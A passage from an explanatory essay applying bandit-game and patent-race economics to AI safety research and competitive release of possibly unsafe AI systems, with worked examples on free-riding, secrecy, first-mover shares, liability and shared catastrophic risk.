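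Taking turns with a limited number of swaps speeds up experimentation but does not increase the total amount, because whoever takes the last turn still stops at a belief of 0.143. If the players swap infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, there is no last turn. Each player experiments a little because the rival will take over only once the belief has fallen far enough. The players can then get as close as they like to the joint stopping belief of 0.083, but they get there too slowly because only one of them experiments at a time.

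This last result depends on players being able to switch at any instant. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) treats infinite switching as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals. Companies that set research budgets quarterly could not switch this way.

### Splitting the prize in the research example

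The earlier research developer, with a signal rate of 0.5, a cost of 1 a year and a prize of 10, stopped at a belief of 0.2. Suppose there are two such developers, and a breakthrough by either brings each of them 5, perhaps because it shows both developers how to make their products acceptable to customers. The total prize is still 10, so jointly they should also stop at 0.2.

A developer deciding for itself compares the cost of 1 with its own gain, so it stops when p × 0.5 × 5 = 1, or p = 0.4. The developers therefore do 0.8 years of research in total instead of 2.8, and their chance of success falls from 37.5% to 16.7%. Their combined payoff after research costs is 0.93 instead of 1.61.

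The two developers also have to decide who does the work. If one developer does it all, that developer can expect 0.09 after its costs, while the other can expect 0.83 for doing nothing. This example has no discounting, so neither loses anything by waiting, and each has a reason to wait for the other to do the work.

Sharing the costs as well as the prize would solve the problem. If each developer paid half of every research bill, it would compare a gain of 5 with a cost of 0.5 and continue to 0.2. But a developer can easily exaggerate how much research it has done. Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, consider a team whose members cannot see one another's effort and, left alone, free-ride and put work off. Their contract restores the efficient amount of work by dividing the profit from a breakthrough according to what the team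 knows in each period. It needs no outside money and still gives every member part of the profit.

Their model also has a different stopping rule. Players choose how much effort to spend in each period, and additional effort within a period brings diminishing returns. Without a breakthrough, an efficient team therefore reduces its effort gradually towards zero but never stops entirely. The abrupt stop in the model of Keller and colleagues depends on every hour of research being as productive as the one before.

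### How a rival can encourage experimentation

Bolton and Harris also found that an "encouragement effect" works against free-riding. In their model, information arrives as a noisy stream of payoffs, each of which moves the belief slightly up or down. A player that experiments today may get encouraging results that lead its rivals to experiment tomorrow, and it can then learn from their results.

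*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) sets out two requirements for the effect. One player's experiments must make others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments must be useful to the first player. A conclusive signal does not meet the second requirement, because a player that has found proof has nothing more to learn.

Keller and Rady therefore let a bad risky policy succeed occasionally too. Suppose that successes arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year if the policy is safe and 0.1 if it is not. If the players believe the policy is safe with probability 0.2, one success raises that probability to 0.56. That may be enough for a rival to resume experimenting, and the rival's results will be useful because the players still don't know whether the policy is safe. Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov equilibrium of this model, at least one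 player continues experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop.

The effect only partly offsets free-riding. Hörner and colleagues calculate an example with five players and inconclusive news. A lone player stops experimenting when belief falls to 0.45, and five players acting jointly stop at 0.27. In the equilibrium where all five follow the same Markov rule, they stop at 0.40 and work at full effort only above 0.53.

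The encouragement effect also depends on players discounting the future. Encouraging a rival to experiment makes its information arrive sooner, which doesn't benefit a perfectly patient player. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, where players are perfectly patient, free-riding remains but the encouragement effect disappears.

Research that builds on earlier research may encourage more experimentation than a search for a single answer. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators who divide their resources between exploring, which adds to public knowledge, and exploiting what they already know for private profit. Shared knowledge accumulates faster and leads to better innovations later, which gives innovators more reason to explore. Li finds that this feedback can offset much of the free-riding. Safety research may work partly this way if one company's testing method makes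 the next company's tests more productive.

### When the news is bad

Under bad-news learning, rivals encourage experimentation even when a single event is conclusive. In Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns*, players choose between a familiar machine with a known running cost and a new one that may break down. In the simplest version, a good new machine never fails, so everyone returns to the old one after the first failure.

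Let the old machine cost s a year. A bad new machine fails at rate b, and each failure costs h. Converted to the belief that the new machine is safe, their rule for N players acting jointly is to use it when p is above

r(bh - s) / [b(rh + Ns)]

To compare this with the earlier example, take r = 0.1, b = 0.5, s = 1 and h = 4. Then a good new machine saves 1 a year relative to the old one, and a bad one loses 1 a year on average. The stakes and thresholds are the same as before, with thresholds of 0.143 for a lone player and 0.083 for two players acting jointly.

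In equilibrium, however, where each player follows its own interest and both use the same rule, the players are willing to try the new machine at any belief above 0.119. At a belief of 0.13, a lone player would refuse to try it, but two players would each start by giving it about 2% of their effort. If nothing breaks, they increase that share over time.

A clean record leads the rival to start experimenting too, and the rival's experience is still valuable because a clean record never proves safety. Keller and Rady note that this effect would lead aircraft makers to try lithium-ion batteries earlier, even if they weren't competing for customers.

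In each of the two examples, both players use the same rule. The table shows the share of effort each player devotes to the risky policy.

| Belief that the risky policy is safe | Waiting for proof of safety | Watching for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 0.30 | 22% | 59% |
| 0.40 | 97% | 100% |

Above a belief of 0.353, players watching for failures do exactly what they would do if they were acting jointly. Both use the new machine fully until the first failure, and then both stop. Shared reports also limit the damage from an unsafe system in this model, because the first failure stops both developers. Without shared reports, each developer continues until it has a failure of its own.

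Keller and Rady find that, at more pessimistic beliefs, players may oddly refuse free information if it would move the belief only slightly, because it would also change how much their rivals experiment. They also find that, at these beliefs, in equilibria where players take different roles, a player that free-rides when experiments are expensive ends up worse off than the one that runs them.

### Threatening to stop

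Markov strategies rule out a simple remedy, which is for each player to threaten to stop experimenting if its rival stops. Hörner and colleagues let players remember and respond to what others have done. The best equilibria resemble a "grim trigger", a strategy in which one breach of an agreement ends cooperation.

If everyone stops experimenting when one player does, each player has to weigh what it gives up by experimenting against the information from all the players' experiments. A group maximising its combined payoff makes the same comparison. The threat of stopping therefore leads players to experiment as much as is best for the group, provided that they would carry it out and that it would leave a player who withdrew worse off.

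Both conditions hold when news arrives as a noisy stream. Good news is always likely in the next moment, so a player that causes everyone to stop gives up something valuable. But each piece of news changes beliefs only slightly. After a little good news, a lone player is still too pessimistic to experiment, so stopping remains the best reply when everyone else has stopped. Hörner and colleagues prove that players can then reach the joint optimum if they can respond to one another quickly enough.

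With a conclusive breakthrough signal, the threat to stop restores the speed of experimentation but not the full amount. When the belief is close to 0.143, players are about to stop anyway, so a shirker loses almost nothing if the other player stops. If the signal arrives, everyone adopts the risky policy permanently, so nobody would carry out the threat. In the best equilibrium, both players therefore work at full effort until the belief falls to 0.143 and then stop.

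Inconclusive successes fall between these cases. Players can reach the joint optimum only if a lone player would still be unwilling to experiment after a success at the joint stopping belief. The more a success raises the belief, the less credible the threat becomes.

The next table compares these outcomes for the example with a conclusive signal, starting from a belief of 0.5. Payoffs are averaged per player and expressed as a steady yearly income. The safe policy alone would yield 1.

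| Arrangement | Stopping belief | Years to reach 0.2 without a signal | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 0.143 | 2.8 | 1.291 |
| Two players, same Markov rule | 0.143, never quite reached | 9.4 | 1.315 |
| Two players, most unequal turns | 0.143 | 2.4 | 1.339 |
| Two players, threat to stop | 0.143 | 1.4 | 1.348 |
| Two players acting jointly | 0.083 | 1.4 | 1.358 |

Most of the loss in this example comes from delay. Players who use the threat still give up too early, but they achieve 86% of the possible gain from working together, compared with 36% when both follow the same Markov rule.

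Hörner and colleagues show what players could sustain, but players may not achieve it, because the same model also has equilibria in which they do no better than a lone player. AI companies would also need to see how much safety research their rivals were doing and believe that those rivals would cut their own research in response to shirking.

### Safety research and dangerous experiments

Whether free-riding is harmful depends on what the experiment involves. In the research example, the developers work in-house and endanger nobody. If they each gain 5 from a success, they give up on two-thirds of safe systems before proving them safe. If they acted jointly, they would give up on only a quarter. Free-riding therefore leaves them with more systems that they must either shelve or release without proof.

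If a company can learn only by deploying the system, free-riding also reduces the public's exposure to it. At a belief of 0.3, two developers acting jointly would both deploy fully. If they instead wait for proof of safety and free-ride on each other, their combined deployment is only 44% of what one developer would do alone. The joint optimum is best for the developers, but it ignores harm to others that they don't pay for. Once that harm is counted, the joint optimum may involve too much experimentation, and free-riding may bring the developers closer to what society would choose.

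Learning from failures weakens this protection. A company that sees a rival deploy without an incident becomes more confident and may expand its own deployment. The prospect of learning from each other can also lead both companies to start deploying with less confidence than either would need to start alone. Sharing incident reports helps companies stop sooner after an incident, but it may also make them more willing to start.

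A subsidy for experimentation would also affect the two cases differently. In the research example with a split prize, a grant covering half of each developer's costs would lower the stopping belief from 0.4 to 0.2 and restore the joint optimum. If the experiment were deploying an unproven system, a subsidy would pay developers to expose the public to it for longer.

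## Why a prize for being first speeds it up

Developers that share findings but don't compete for customers tend to leave research to one another. AI companies compete for customers, and the first to prove that its system is safe may take much of the market, which gives each company a reason to do the research itself. We assume for now that all research happens in-house and endangers nobody.

### When the winner takes everything

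The research developer now has an identical rival. Both start with a belief of 0.5, have a signal rate of 0.5 and a cost of 1 a year, and compete for a single prize of 10. The first to receive the breakthrough signal gets the whole prize, and the other gets nothing. For each developer, another week of research costs the same as it would without a rival and has the same chance of winning the same prize. Each therefore stops at a belief of 0.2, as a single developer would.

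Competition speeds up experimentation without changing the total amount. With two developers at work, the odds fall twice as fast, so the belief reaches 0.2 after 1.4 years instead of 2.8. Between them they still do 2.8 years of research and succeed 37.5% of the time, but the chance of proof within the first year rises from 20% to 32%.

When the same two developers split the prize equally, they gave up at a belief of 0.4, and each wanted the other to do the work. When only the first to succeed gets the prize, waiting is a mistake, because a developer whose rival succeeds gets nothing. The developers' combined payoff is 1.61, the same as a single developer's. At a discount rate of 0.1, racing would give them a slightly higher combined payoff, 1.55 compared with 1.49, because they would collect the prize sooner.

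More rivals would speed things up further. Five developers would reach 0.2 in less than seven months, and each could expect to earn 0.32. But a prize like this can also attract too many competitors. If each developer first had to spend 0.3 on a laboratory, all five could still expect a small profit, but the laboratories would use up 1.5 of the developers' combined expected earnings of 1.61. A single developer would spend only 0.3 and be just as likely to succeed.

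The example also fixes how hard each developer can work. If developers could buy extra speed at a rising cost, they would probably buy too much, because part of the gain from working faster is a prize that the rival would otherwise have won. Dosis and Muthoo (2019) point out in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* that firms invest too much in all the patent-race models from around 1980.

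### When the loser keeps part of the market

A developer that comes second may still earn something, perhaps by adapting the winner's proof to its own system. Let the first developer get a share k of the prize V and the second get the rest. A developer whose rival has stopped compares the cost c with its own expected gain, p × a × k × V, so it gives up at

p = c / (a k V)

If its rival is still working, a developer can also leave the next piece of research to the rival. It then saves the cost, but if that research succeeds it gets only (1 - k)V instead of kV. Without discounting, it prefers to do the work itself only if

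p × a × (2k - 1) × V > c

With the example's numbers, the two conditions give the following results.

| First-mover share | Stopping belief | Total research, in developer-years | Chance of success | Combined payoff | Prefers to leave the work to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 16.7% | 0.93 | always |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 25.0% | 1.31 | always |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 33.3% | 1.57 | below 0.33 |
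| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 37.5% | 1.61 | never |

The first-mover share therefore affects both how much research gets done and how fast. With a share of 0.8, both developers work until the belief falls to 0.33, which takes about eight months. After that, each still thinks the research is worth doing but would rather its rival did it. With a share of 0.7 or less, each would rather wait from the start. A small advantage for the winner increases the amount of research that one developer would be willing to finish, but it does not determine which developer should do it.

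### When losing hurts

Suppose that the winner gets 10 and the loser loses 4, perhaps because customers abandon its existing product. A breakthrough is then worth 6 to the two developers together. If they maximised their combined payoff, they would stop when p × 0.5 × 6 = 1, at a belief of 0.33.

Neither developer will stop at that belief if it can choose for itself. A year of research costs 1 there, but a developer working alone gains at a rate of 1.67 a year because it ignores how its success would affect the other. Both therefore continue at least until the belief reaches 0.2.

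The developers may continue even after their belief falls below 0.2. A developer that expects its rival to continue must also count the loss it would suffer if the rival succeeded. Winning is worth 14 more than losing, so research remains worthwhile for each until p × 0.5 × 14 = 1, at a belief of 0.14. Any common stopping belief between 0.14 and 0.2 can be an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

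Stopping at 0.33 would give the two developers a combined payoff of 0.31. The payoff falls to 0.11 at 0.2 and to -0.13 at 0.14, where both would have been better off if neither had started.

This is too much research from the developers' point of view, but not necessarily from everyone else's. The research is harmless, and if the developers continue to 0.14, the chance of proving the system safe rises to 42%, from 25% at the joint optimum. Customers who benefit from that proof might prefer the rivalry, even though it is wasteful for the developers.

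### When one success is not enough

A breakthrough may also be only the first step towards a product. Dosis and Muthoo study two firms that must each complete a research stage and then a development stage. The first to complete both wins the whole prize. Each firm observes the other's actions and results. When one completes the research stage, its rival learns that the project is feasible but also falls behind.

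If the product isn't very valuable, the rival drops out and the leader continues alone. If the product is valuable enough, the rival stays in, because it now knows from the leader's success that the project can work. The leader would prefer it to leave. Raising the product's value can therefore reduce what a firm gains from succeeding first.

For example, suppose that each firm has a 10% chance of success in each period if the project is feasible, and that research costs 1 a period. A rival that has fallen behind then stays in the race only if the product is worth more than about 32.7. A firm that completes the research stage can therefore expect another 22 from a product worth 32, but only 17.4 from one worth 33. The last firm still doing research would give up when its belief that the project is feasible fell to 0.45 if the product were worth 32, and to 0.57 if it were worth 33.

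Dosis and Muthoo find that firms stop research at the efficient point for low-value products but may stop too early for high-value ones. Once a firm reaches the development stage, however, competition leads to too much effort. If early findings help rivals, a prize for being first can therefore cause too little research early in a project and too much late in it.

### Hiding what an experiment found

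The models so far assume that each developer knows whether its rival has succeeded. In a winner-take-all race, a developer would find out anyway when its rival claimed the prize. But developers can often hide their results, and secrecy may lead them to do more research.

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) examine secrecy without competition for a prize. Two players take turns choosing between a safe policy and a risky one. Each sees which policy the other chooses but not the result. After a success, a player keeps using the risky policy.

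When a player sees its rival continue, the rival may have succeeded or may still be experimenting without success. Because success is possible, the player is more optimistic than if it had seen the rival fail, so it is willing to experiment for longer. The rival knows this and may continue after a failure to keep the player experimenting, hoping to learn from the player's next experiment.

The players don't encourage each other forever. If a player would continue whether or not it had succeeded, its persistence carries no information, so the other player learns only from its own failures and eventually gives up. Renault and colleagues prove that, when the risky policy is bad, players with private results always stop eventually and run at least as many experiments as they would with public results.

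For example, suppose a trial costs 1 and a good policy succeeds half the time, paying 4 when it does. A payoff in the next period is worth half as much as one now, and the players initially believe the policy is good with probability 0.5. If results are public and the first player fails, that probability falls to 0.33 and both players stop. If results are private, the second player doesn't know the first has failed, so it runs its own trial. Two is also the number of trials that maximises their combined payoff.

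If the initial belief were 0.46, the players would still make two trials in private, but the best number would be one. More generally, Renault and colleagues find that the number of experiments on a bad policy is between the optimum minus two and twice the optimum. These limits apply when players don't randomise and everyone takes a switch to the safe policy as a sign of failure. Equilibria of this type don't always exist, especially when players are very patient. Players may then have to randomise, and sometimes they stop too early.

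More experimentation doesn't necessarily make the players better off. In the example with a belief of 0.5, secrecy produces the right number of trials but lowers the players' combined payoff from 0.60 to 0.58, when 0.64 is possible. The payoff falls short of 0.64 because information arrives late. If the first player fails and the second succeeds, the first has already switched to the safe policy by the time the second player's next choice reveals the success.

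One remedy is to let the players talk, but only after some time. Renault and colleagues cite earlier work by Heidhues and colleagues in which players can send each other messages. A player that knows the policy is good has no reason to lie about it, and the players can reach the optimum if they start out optimistic enough. Much depends on how long they wait before telling the truth.

### When a rival's exit is the only news

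A developer competing for a prize doesn't want to encourage its rival. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, study a winner-take-all race in which each firm starts with private evidence about how promising the project is. From then on, each firm sees only whether its rival is still in the race, and a firm that leaves can't return.

As long as its rival stays, each firm can assume that the rival's evidence wasn't bad enough to make it leave, so both may stay too long. In one worked example, two identical firms with equally encouraging evidence compete for a prize worth a year's research costs. They would leave after six months without a breakthrough if they could see each other's evidence, but they stay for almost eight months if they can't.

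When one firm leaves, its rival learns how weak the departing firm's evidence was. If the rival was already close to leaving, it leaves immediately and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". It can make firms with quite different costs abandon a project at almost the same moment, which would hardly ever happen if their evidence were public. Moscarini and Squintani suggest "fifth-generation" computing, a type of hardware built around massive parallelism, as a possible example. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe took it up in the 1980s and abandoned it in the early 1990s.

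Private evidence can lengthen or shorten the total time firms spend in the race, compared with public evidence. The total is longer when the survivor's curse occurs. But in the worked example, it is shorter if the less efficient firm has much better evidence and outlasts its rival. An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007), shows that pessimistic firms can leave so early that there is too little research overall, if society is impatient for the result.

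Secrecy therefore has different effects in the two models. Without a prize for being first, players keep going partly in order to attract each other's help. In a race, firms may stay because they overestimate what their rival knows, or leave because they see only their own discouraging evidence.

### Dead ends that nobody reports

A firm that learns an approach doesn't work can gain by letting its rival continue with it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) analyses a race in which two firms start on a risky line of research that may lead to a valuable product or to nothing. Either can switch to a safer line with a smaller prize, and neither can see which line the other is working on. A firm that finds the risky line is a dead end switches without telling its rival, which then wastes time on an approach that has already failed.

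Secrecy can also lead a firm to make the opposite mistake and abandon a good project. Suppose that each firm would discover whether the risky line is good at a rate of 0.5 a year, and that both initially put the probability that it is good at 0.5. If they reported dead ends, a year without news would leave that probability unchanged. If they hide dead ends, a firm that hears nothing from its rival for two years lowers it to 0.33, because the rival may have found that the line is bad and moved on.

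In Akcigit and Liu's model, the less productive firm leaves too early, and firms have a reason to hide dead ends whenever the safer line is worth anything. If that line were worth nothing, a firm that found a dead end would have nowhere profitable to go, so it would not benefit from misleading its rival.

They propose paying firms to report failures. A third party would collect regular payments from the firms and use the money to reward a firm each time it disclosed a dead end, as soon as it did so. Research funders have also used penalties to encourage sharing. Under the Bermuda Principles, a 1996 international agreement, scientists who refused to share their human genome data could not receive grants.

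AI companies could face the same problem with safety research. A company that finds a flaw in a safety technique may stop using it without telling its rivals, who continue to rely on it. Disclosing the flaw would save those rivals time and might keep them from mistaking a weak test for proof of safety.

*Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) compares shared and private results when researchers fear that a rival will act first. In its model, competition reduces experimentation because a rival may act while a researcher waits to learn more. Sharing results can make that threat more immediate, but researchers also learn more about whether a breakthrough is possible. Under some conditions, sharing leads to more experimentation and higher welfare.

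### When knowing a rival's position calms a race

Companies and governments also want to know how close their rivals are to succeeding. During the Second World War, American officials did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the American bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use this case to introduce a model of races for dangerous technologies, including advanced AI. Each of two states has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The winner implements the technology, which causes a disaster affecting both states with probability 1 - s, where s is the winner's safety level.

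The better performer doesn't always win. How much a lead matters depends on a number called decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 57% chance of winning when m = 3 and a 73% chance when m = 10. Decisiveness is likely to be low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

Suppose that the winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, the loser always gets 0, and each state knows the other's capability. A little more safety raises the chance that a victory turns out well but lowers the chance of winning. If P is a state's chance of winning, these effects balance at

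s = 1 / [m × (1 - P)]

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. Two equally capable states each win half the time, so both choose s = 2/m. The table compares them with two states whose capabilities differ by 1, which is as much as a state could gain in performance by giving up safety entirely.

| Decisiveness | Probability of disaster, equal rivals | Probability of disaster, one rival far ahead |
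|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 12% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

States that learn they are far apart can compete less fiercely. The leader can be careful, and the other state takes large risks but rarely wins. If states learn they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead, drastically so in a highly decisive race.

Before capabilities become public, neither state knows which of these situations it is in. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own, assuming that every capability within a fixed range is equally likely. They find that public knowledge makes disaster less likely except when the race is highly decisive. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help while companies are still looking for an approach that works, and more likely to do harm if they are all improving the same approach and are almost level.

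The loser's payoff also affects how much risk the rivals take. If the loser received half the value of a safe technology, two equal rivals with m = 10 would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the probability of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. Sharing the prize, which earlier weakened the incentive to do harmless research, here weakens the incentive to take risks.

A large gap can also increase risk, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this work, a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A company or government that publicises a large lead may therefore calm a rival that can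 accept coming second but push a more hostile one to take greater risks.

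## Competing to release a system that may be unsafe

A developer that hurries its safety research may waste money, but the research harms nobody. When two developers each have a finished system and don't know whether it is safe, however, hurrying to release one may win customers but also cause harm.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this problem with two firms and two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe system earns 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one does harm as soon as it is released, and the firm pays a liability L. Everyone then knows the system is unsafe, so the firm withdraws it before the second period.

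The firm learns less from a test than from a release. The test never fails a safe system, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β, so unless β is 1, a system that passes may still be unsafe.

### One firm with a test

Let p be the probability that the system is safe and δ the weight on the second period, which can be above 1 if that period lasts longer than the first. A firm that releases early can expect to earn, in the first period,

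E = p - (1 - p)L

If E is positive, a firm without rivals releases immediately. If E is negative, the firm may still release immediately in order to learn. As long as it expects to make money overall, it prefers early release to testing when

E + δ(1 - p)(1 - β)L > 0

The second term is the harm the firm would do in the second period if its test missed a fault. A firm that released early would already have found the fault and withdrawn the system.

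With the invented values p = 0.7, L = 4 and δ = 2, E is -0.5. Releasing early is worth 0.9 over the two periods, while a perfect test followed by release is worth 1.4. The firm prefers to test as long as the test catches at least 79% of unsafe systems.

Choi and colleagues also ask when the firm's choice is best for society. Suppose that an unsafe system does damage D and that a safe one gives customers a benefit C beyond what they pay. The firm's choice is then best for society when its liability L equals D / (1 + C). If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the right liability is half the damage, because a firm that had to pay for all the damage but collected only half the benefit would be too cautious.

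### Two firms and a share for the first

The firm now has an identical rival. When both firms are on the market, they normally split the revenue and the liability equally. But if one released early and its system proved safe, it keeps a share k of the market in the second period, and the latecomer gets 1 - k.

Assume for now that tests are perfect, so a firm that waits loses time but never releases an unsafe system. Let q be the probability that both systems are safe.

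If the rival waits, a firm that releases early takes the whole first-period payoff, E. In the second period its early release matters only if both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no competitor to share the market with. If both are safe, the firm gets k instead of half. The gain from releasing early is therefore

E + δq(k - 1/2)

If the rival releases early, joining it brings only half the first-period payoff. In the second period, if both systems are safe, the firm gets half the market instead of 1 - k, which is again a difference of k - 1/2. The gain is

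E/2 + δq(k - 1/2)

Using the numbers above, q is 0.7 if safety is perfectly correlated, meaning that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The table shows the gain from releasing early for three first-mover shares.

| First-mover share | Gain if the rival waits | Gain if the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | -0.36 | -0.11 | Both wait |
| 0.75 | -0.15 | +0.10 | Both wait or both release |
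| 0.9 | +0.06 | +0.31 | Both release |

If both firms release early, each expects 0.45, compared with 0.70 if both wait. Neither gets the larger share, because they release at the same time. There is also a 30% chance that both have released an unsafe system, which perfect tests would have prevented. Choi and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for cases where both firms release early although their combined earnings would be higher if neither did.

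At a share of 0.9, each firm releases early regardless of what it expects its rival to do. At 0.75, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this middle case "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. In this case, a firm will wait if it is sure its rival will wait, and it could be sure of that if the rival were a safety-first developer.

The middle case exists because early release has a negative expected payoff, E, in the first period. A firm that releases alone bears all of this expected loss, while a firm that joins its rival bears only half. In this example, early release by both firms is a possible outcome once k passes 0.68 and the only outcome once k passes 0.86.

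A higher liability can counteract a large first-mover share. At k = 0.9, raising the liability from 4 to a little over 4.2 would make waiting a possible outcome again. Ruling out a race would require a liability of about 6.1.

### Why similar systems make the race worse

Going first is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. If the two systems had unrelated faults, both would be safe with probability 0.49 instead of 0.7. Both firms would then wait at a share of 0.75, and at 0.9 they might either wait or release. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the systems' faults are more strongly correlated. They consider a strong correlation realistic because many AI systems are built in similar ways from a few underlying models.

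Correlation between the two systems' safety also gives a firm a reason to hold back, since it can learn about its own system by watching its rival's. When tests are imperfect, a rival's release may be more informative than the firm's own testing. Perfect tests would remove this reason to wait, because the firm would find out anyway whether its system is safe.

In the next table, the safety of the two systems is still perfectly correlated, but the quality of the tests varies. The second column shows what would maximise the firms' combined profit.

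| Unsafe systems caught by each test | Best for the two firms together | k = 0.6 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Early release by one or both | One releases | Both release | Both release |
| 85% | Early release by one or both | Both wait | Both release | Both release |
| 90% | Both wait | Both wait | Both release | Both release |
| 100% | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait or both release | Both release |

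With 85% tests and a share of 0.6, the firms have the opposite problem from a race, because each would like the other to release first. If one released early, the two would earn 0.90 between them, compared with 0.73 if both waited. But the early firm would earn only 0.34, less than the 0.37 it gets if both wait, while its rival would earn 0.56 by watching. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", and it is the free-riding of the earlier bandit models in a different setting.

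Better tests don't steadily reduce the risk of a race. At a share of 0.75, both firms release early with 85% tests, which is also the best joint outcome for them. With 90% tests, they would do better together by waiting, but they still release early. Waiting becomes a possible outcome only when the tests are even better.

Much of the disadvantage of waiting here arises because the firms keep their test results secret from each other. If the systems are unsafe, one missed fault is enough to put an unsafe product on the market, and with two tests that are each 85% accurate, at least one misses the fault 28% of the time. If the firms pooled their results and both held back after either test failed, an unsafe system would get through only about 2% of the time, assuming the tests missed faults independently. Waiting together would then be worth 1.35 instead of 0.73, and the firms would no longer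 need to experiment on the public.

### Racing, holding back and neither

Choi and colleagues map the general case, in which correlation is partial and tests are imperfect, by setting the liability equal to the profit from a safe system and weighting the two periods equally. Early release then loses money on average in the first period whenever a system is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

They find three regimes. At a first-mover share of 0.75, their formulas predict a race to the bottom when the probability that a system is unsafe is between 50% and 60%, and insufficient entry when it is between 60% and about 73%. Above that, neither firm releases early, and neither would if they coordinated. Raising the first-mover share to 0.9 moves the upper limit of the race to the bottom from 60% to 64%.

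A more dangerous system is therefore less likely to set off a race, because the firms themselves expect losses from any harm it causes. The danger is greatest when a system is risky enough that both firms should wait but safe enough that a larger market share can make up for the expected loss.

A combination of risk and first-mover share belongs to the racing regime if a race occurs for at least some levels of test quality and correlation, so a race need not occur at every level. Choi and colleagues also assume that, when two outcomes are possible, the firms reach the one that is better for both. Dropping that assumption adds the FOMO-driven cases and makes races considerably more common. They can then occur even where the systems' faults are unrelated, or where the main problem would otherwise be too little entry.

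Insufficient entry has another cause besides free-riding on information. If each system is probably unsafe and the systems' faults are unrelated, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market.

"Insufficient" here means that more early release would raise the firms' combined profit, though it may not benefit society. Choi and colleagues prove that if the damage is large enough, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society is best off when neither firm releases early. Free-riding would then protect the public by discouraging early release, even though it lowers the firms' combined profit. In the example with 85% tests, society is better off if both firms wait when the damage is more than about 5.2 times what a safe system is worth to firms and customers in one period.

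### Changing the incentive to be first

Choi and colleagues propose two steps. The first is to set liability so that the firms' joint interest matches society's. The firms would still be rivals, so the second is to reduce the first-mover share or the similarity between systems. They suggest public support for open-source and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and more computing power and data for academic researchers. Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, if governments can't change these conditions enough.

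Open-weight models could reduce the leader's advantage by giving customers an alternative, but they could also make companies' systems more alike if many build on the same one. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, whereas in the bandit model, withdrawal limits the harm to one period.

### When the loser suffers the disaster too

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits loses nothing if its rival's system does harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers a disaster that hurts both competitors equally, whichever of them caused it. The competitors are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

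Tan starts from continuous-time models of preemption. If going first at some date is worth more than going second, each competitor would rather move slightly earlier than let its rival go first. They keep undercutting each other until the two positions are worth the same. In the usual version of these models, the leader can lose only what it has invested, and both competitors may hold back if there is enough uncertainty.

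Suppose that deployment costs I, that a safe system creates a market worth V, and that an unsafe one costs each competitor D. In the notation used above, the leader can expect

pkV - (1 - p)D - I

and the follower

p(1 - k)V - (1 - p)D

The expected disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better than going second when

V > I / [p(2k - 1)]

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A competitor that expects its rival to deploy has the same reason to deploy first, however bad the disaster would be.

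Deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds [I + (1 - p)D] / (pk). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because both sides deploy there even though each expects a loss. With a 0.7 probability of safety, a first-mover share of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a disaster loss of 30 for each side, the region runs from V = 1.8 to V = 15.9. A worse disaster widens the region by raising only its upper limit, which would reach 30.2 if the disaster loss were 60.

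This argument depends on Tan's assumption that if one competitor waits, its rival is certain to deploy immediately. If V is 10, going first is worth -3.7 and going second -8.3, so going first is better. But if neither deploys, each gets 0. A competitor that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and the size of the disaster would again be a strong reason to do so.

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In the nuclear case, a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue, so its threshold for striking rises with the destruction a war would cause. Tan argues that AGI is different because the rival is already racing. That may be true of a particular race, but Tan assumes it rather than deriving it from the model. When Tan later considers reliable monitoring, a leader that sees its rival is far from deployment does weigh the disaster again. But Tan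 warns that once both are close to being able to deploy, the same monitoring could set off a sprint.
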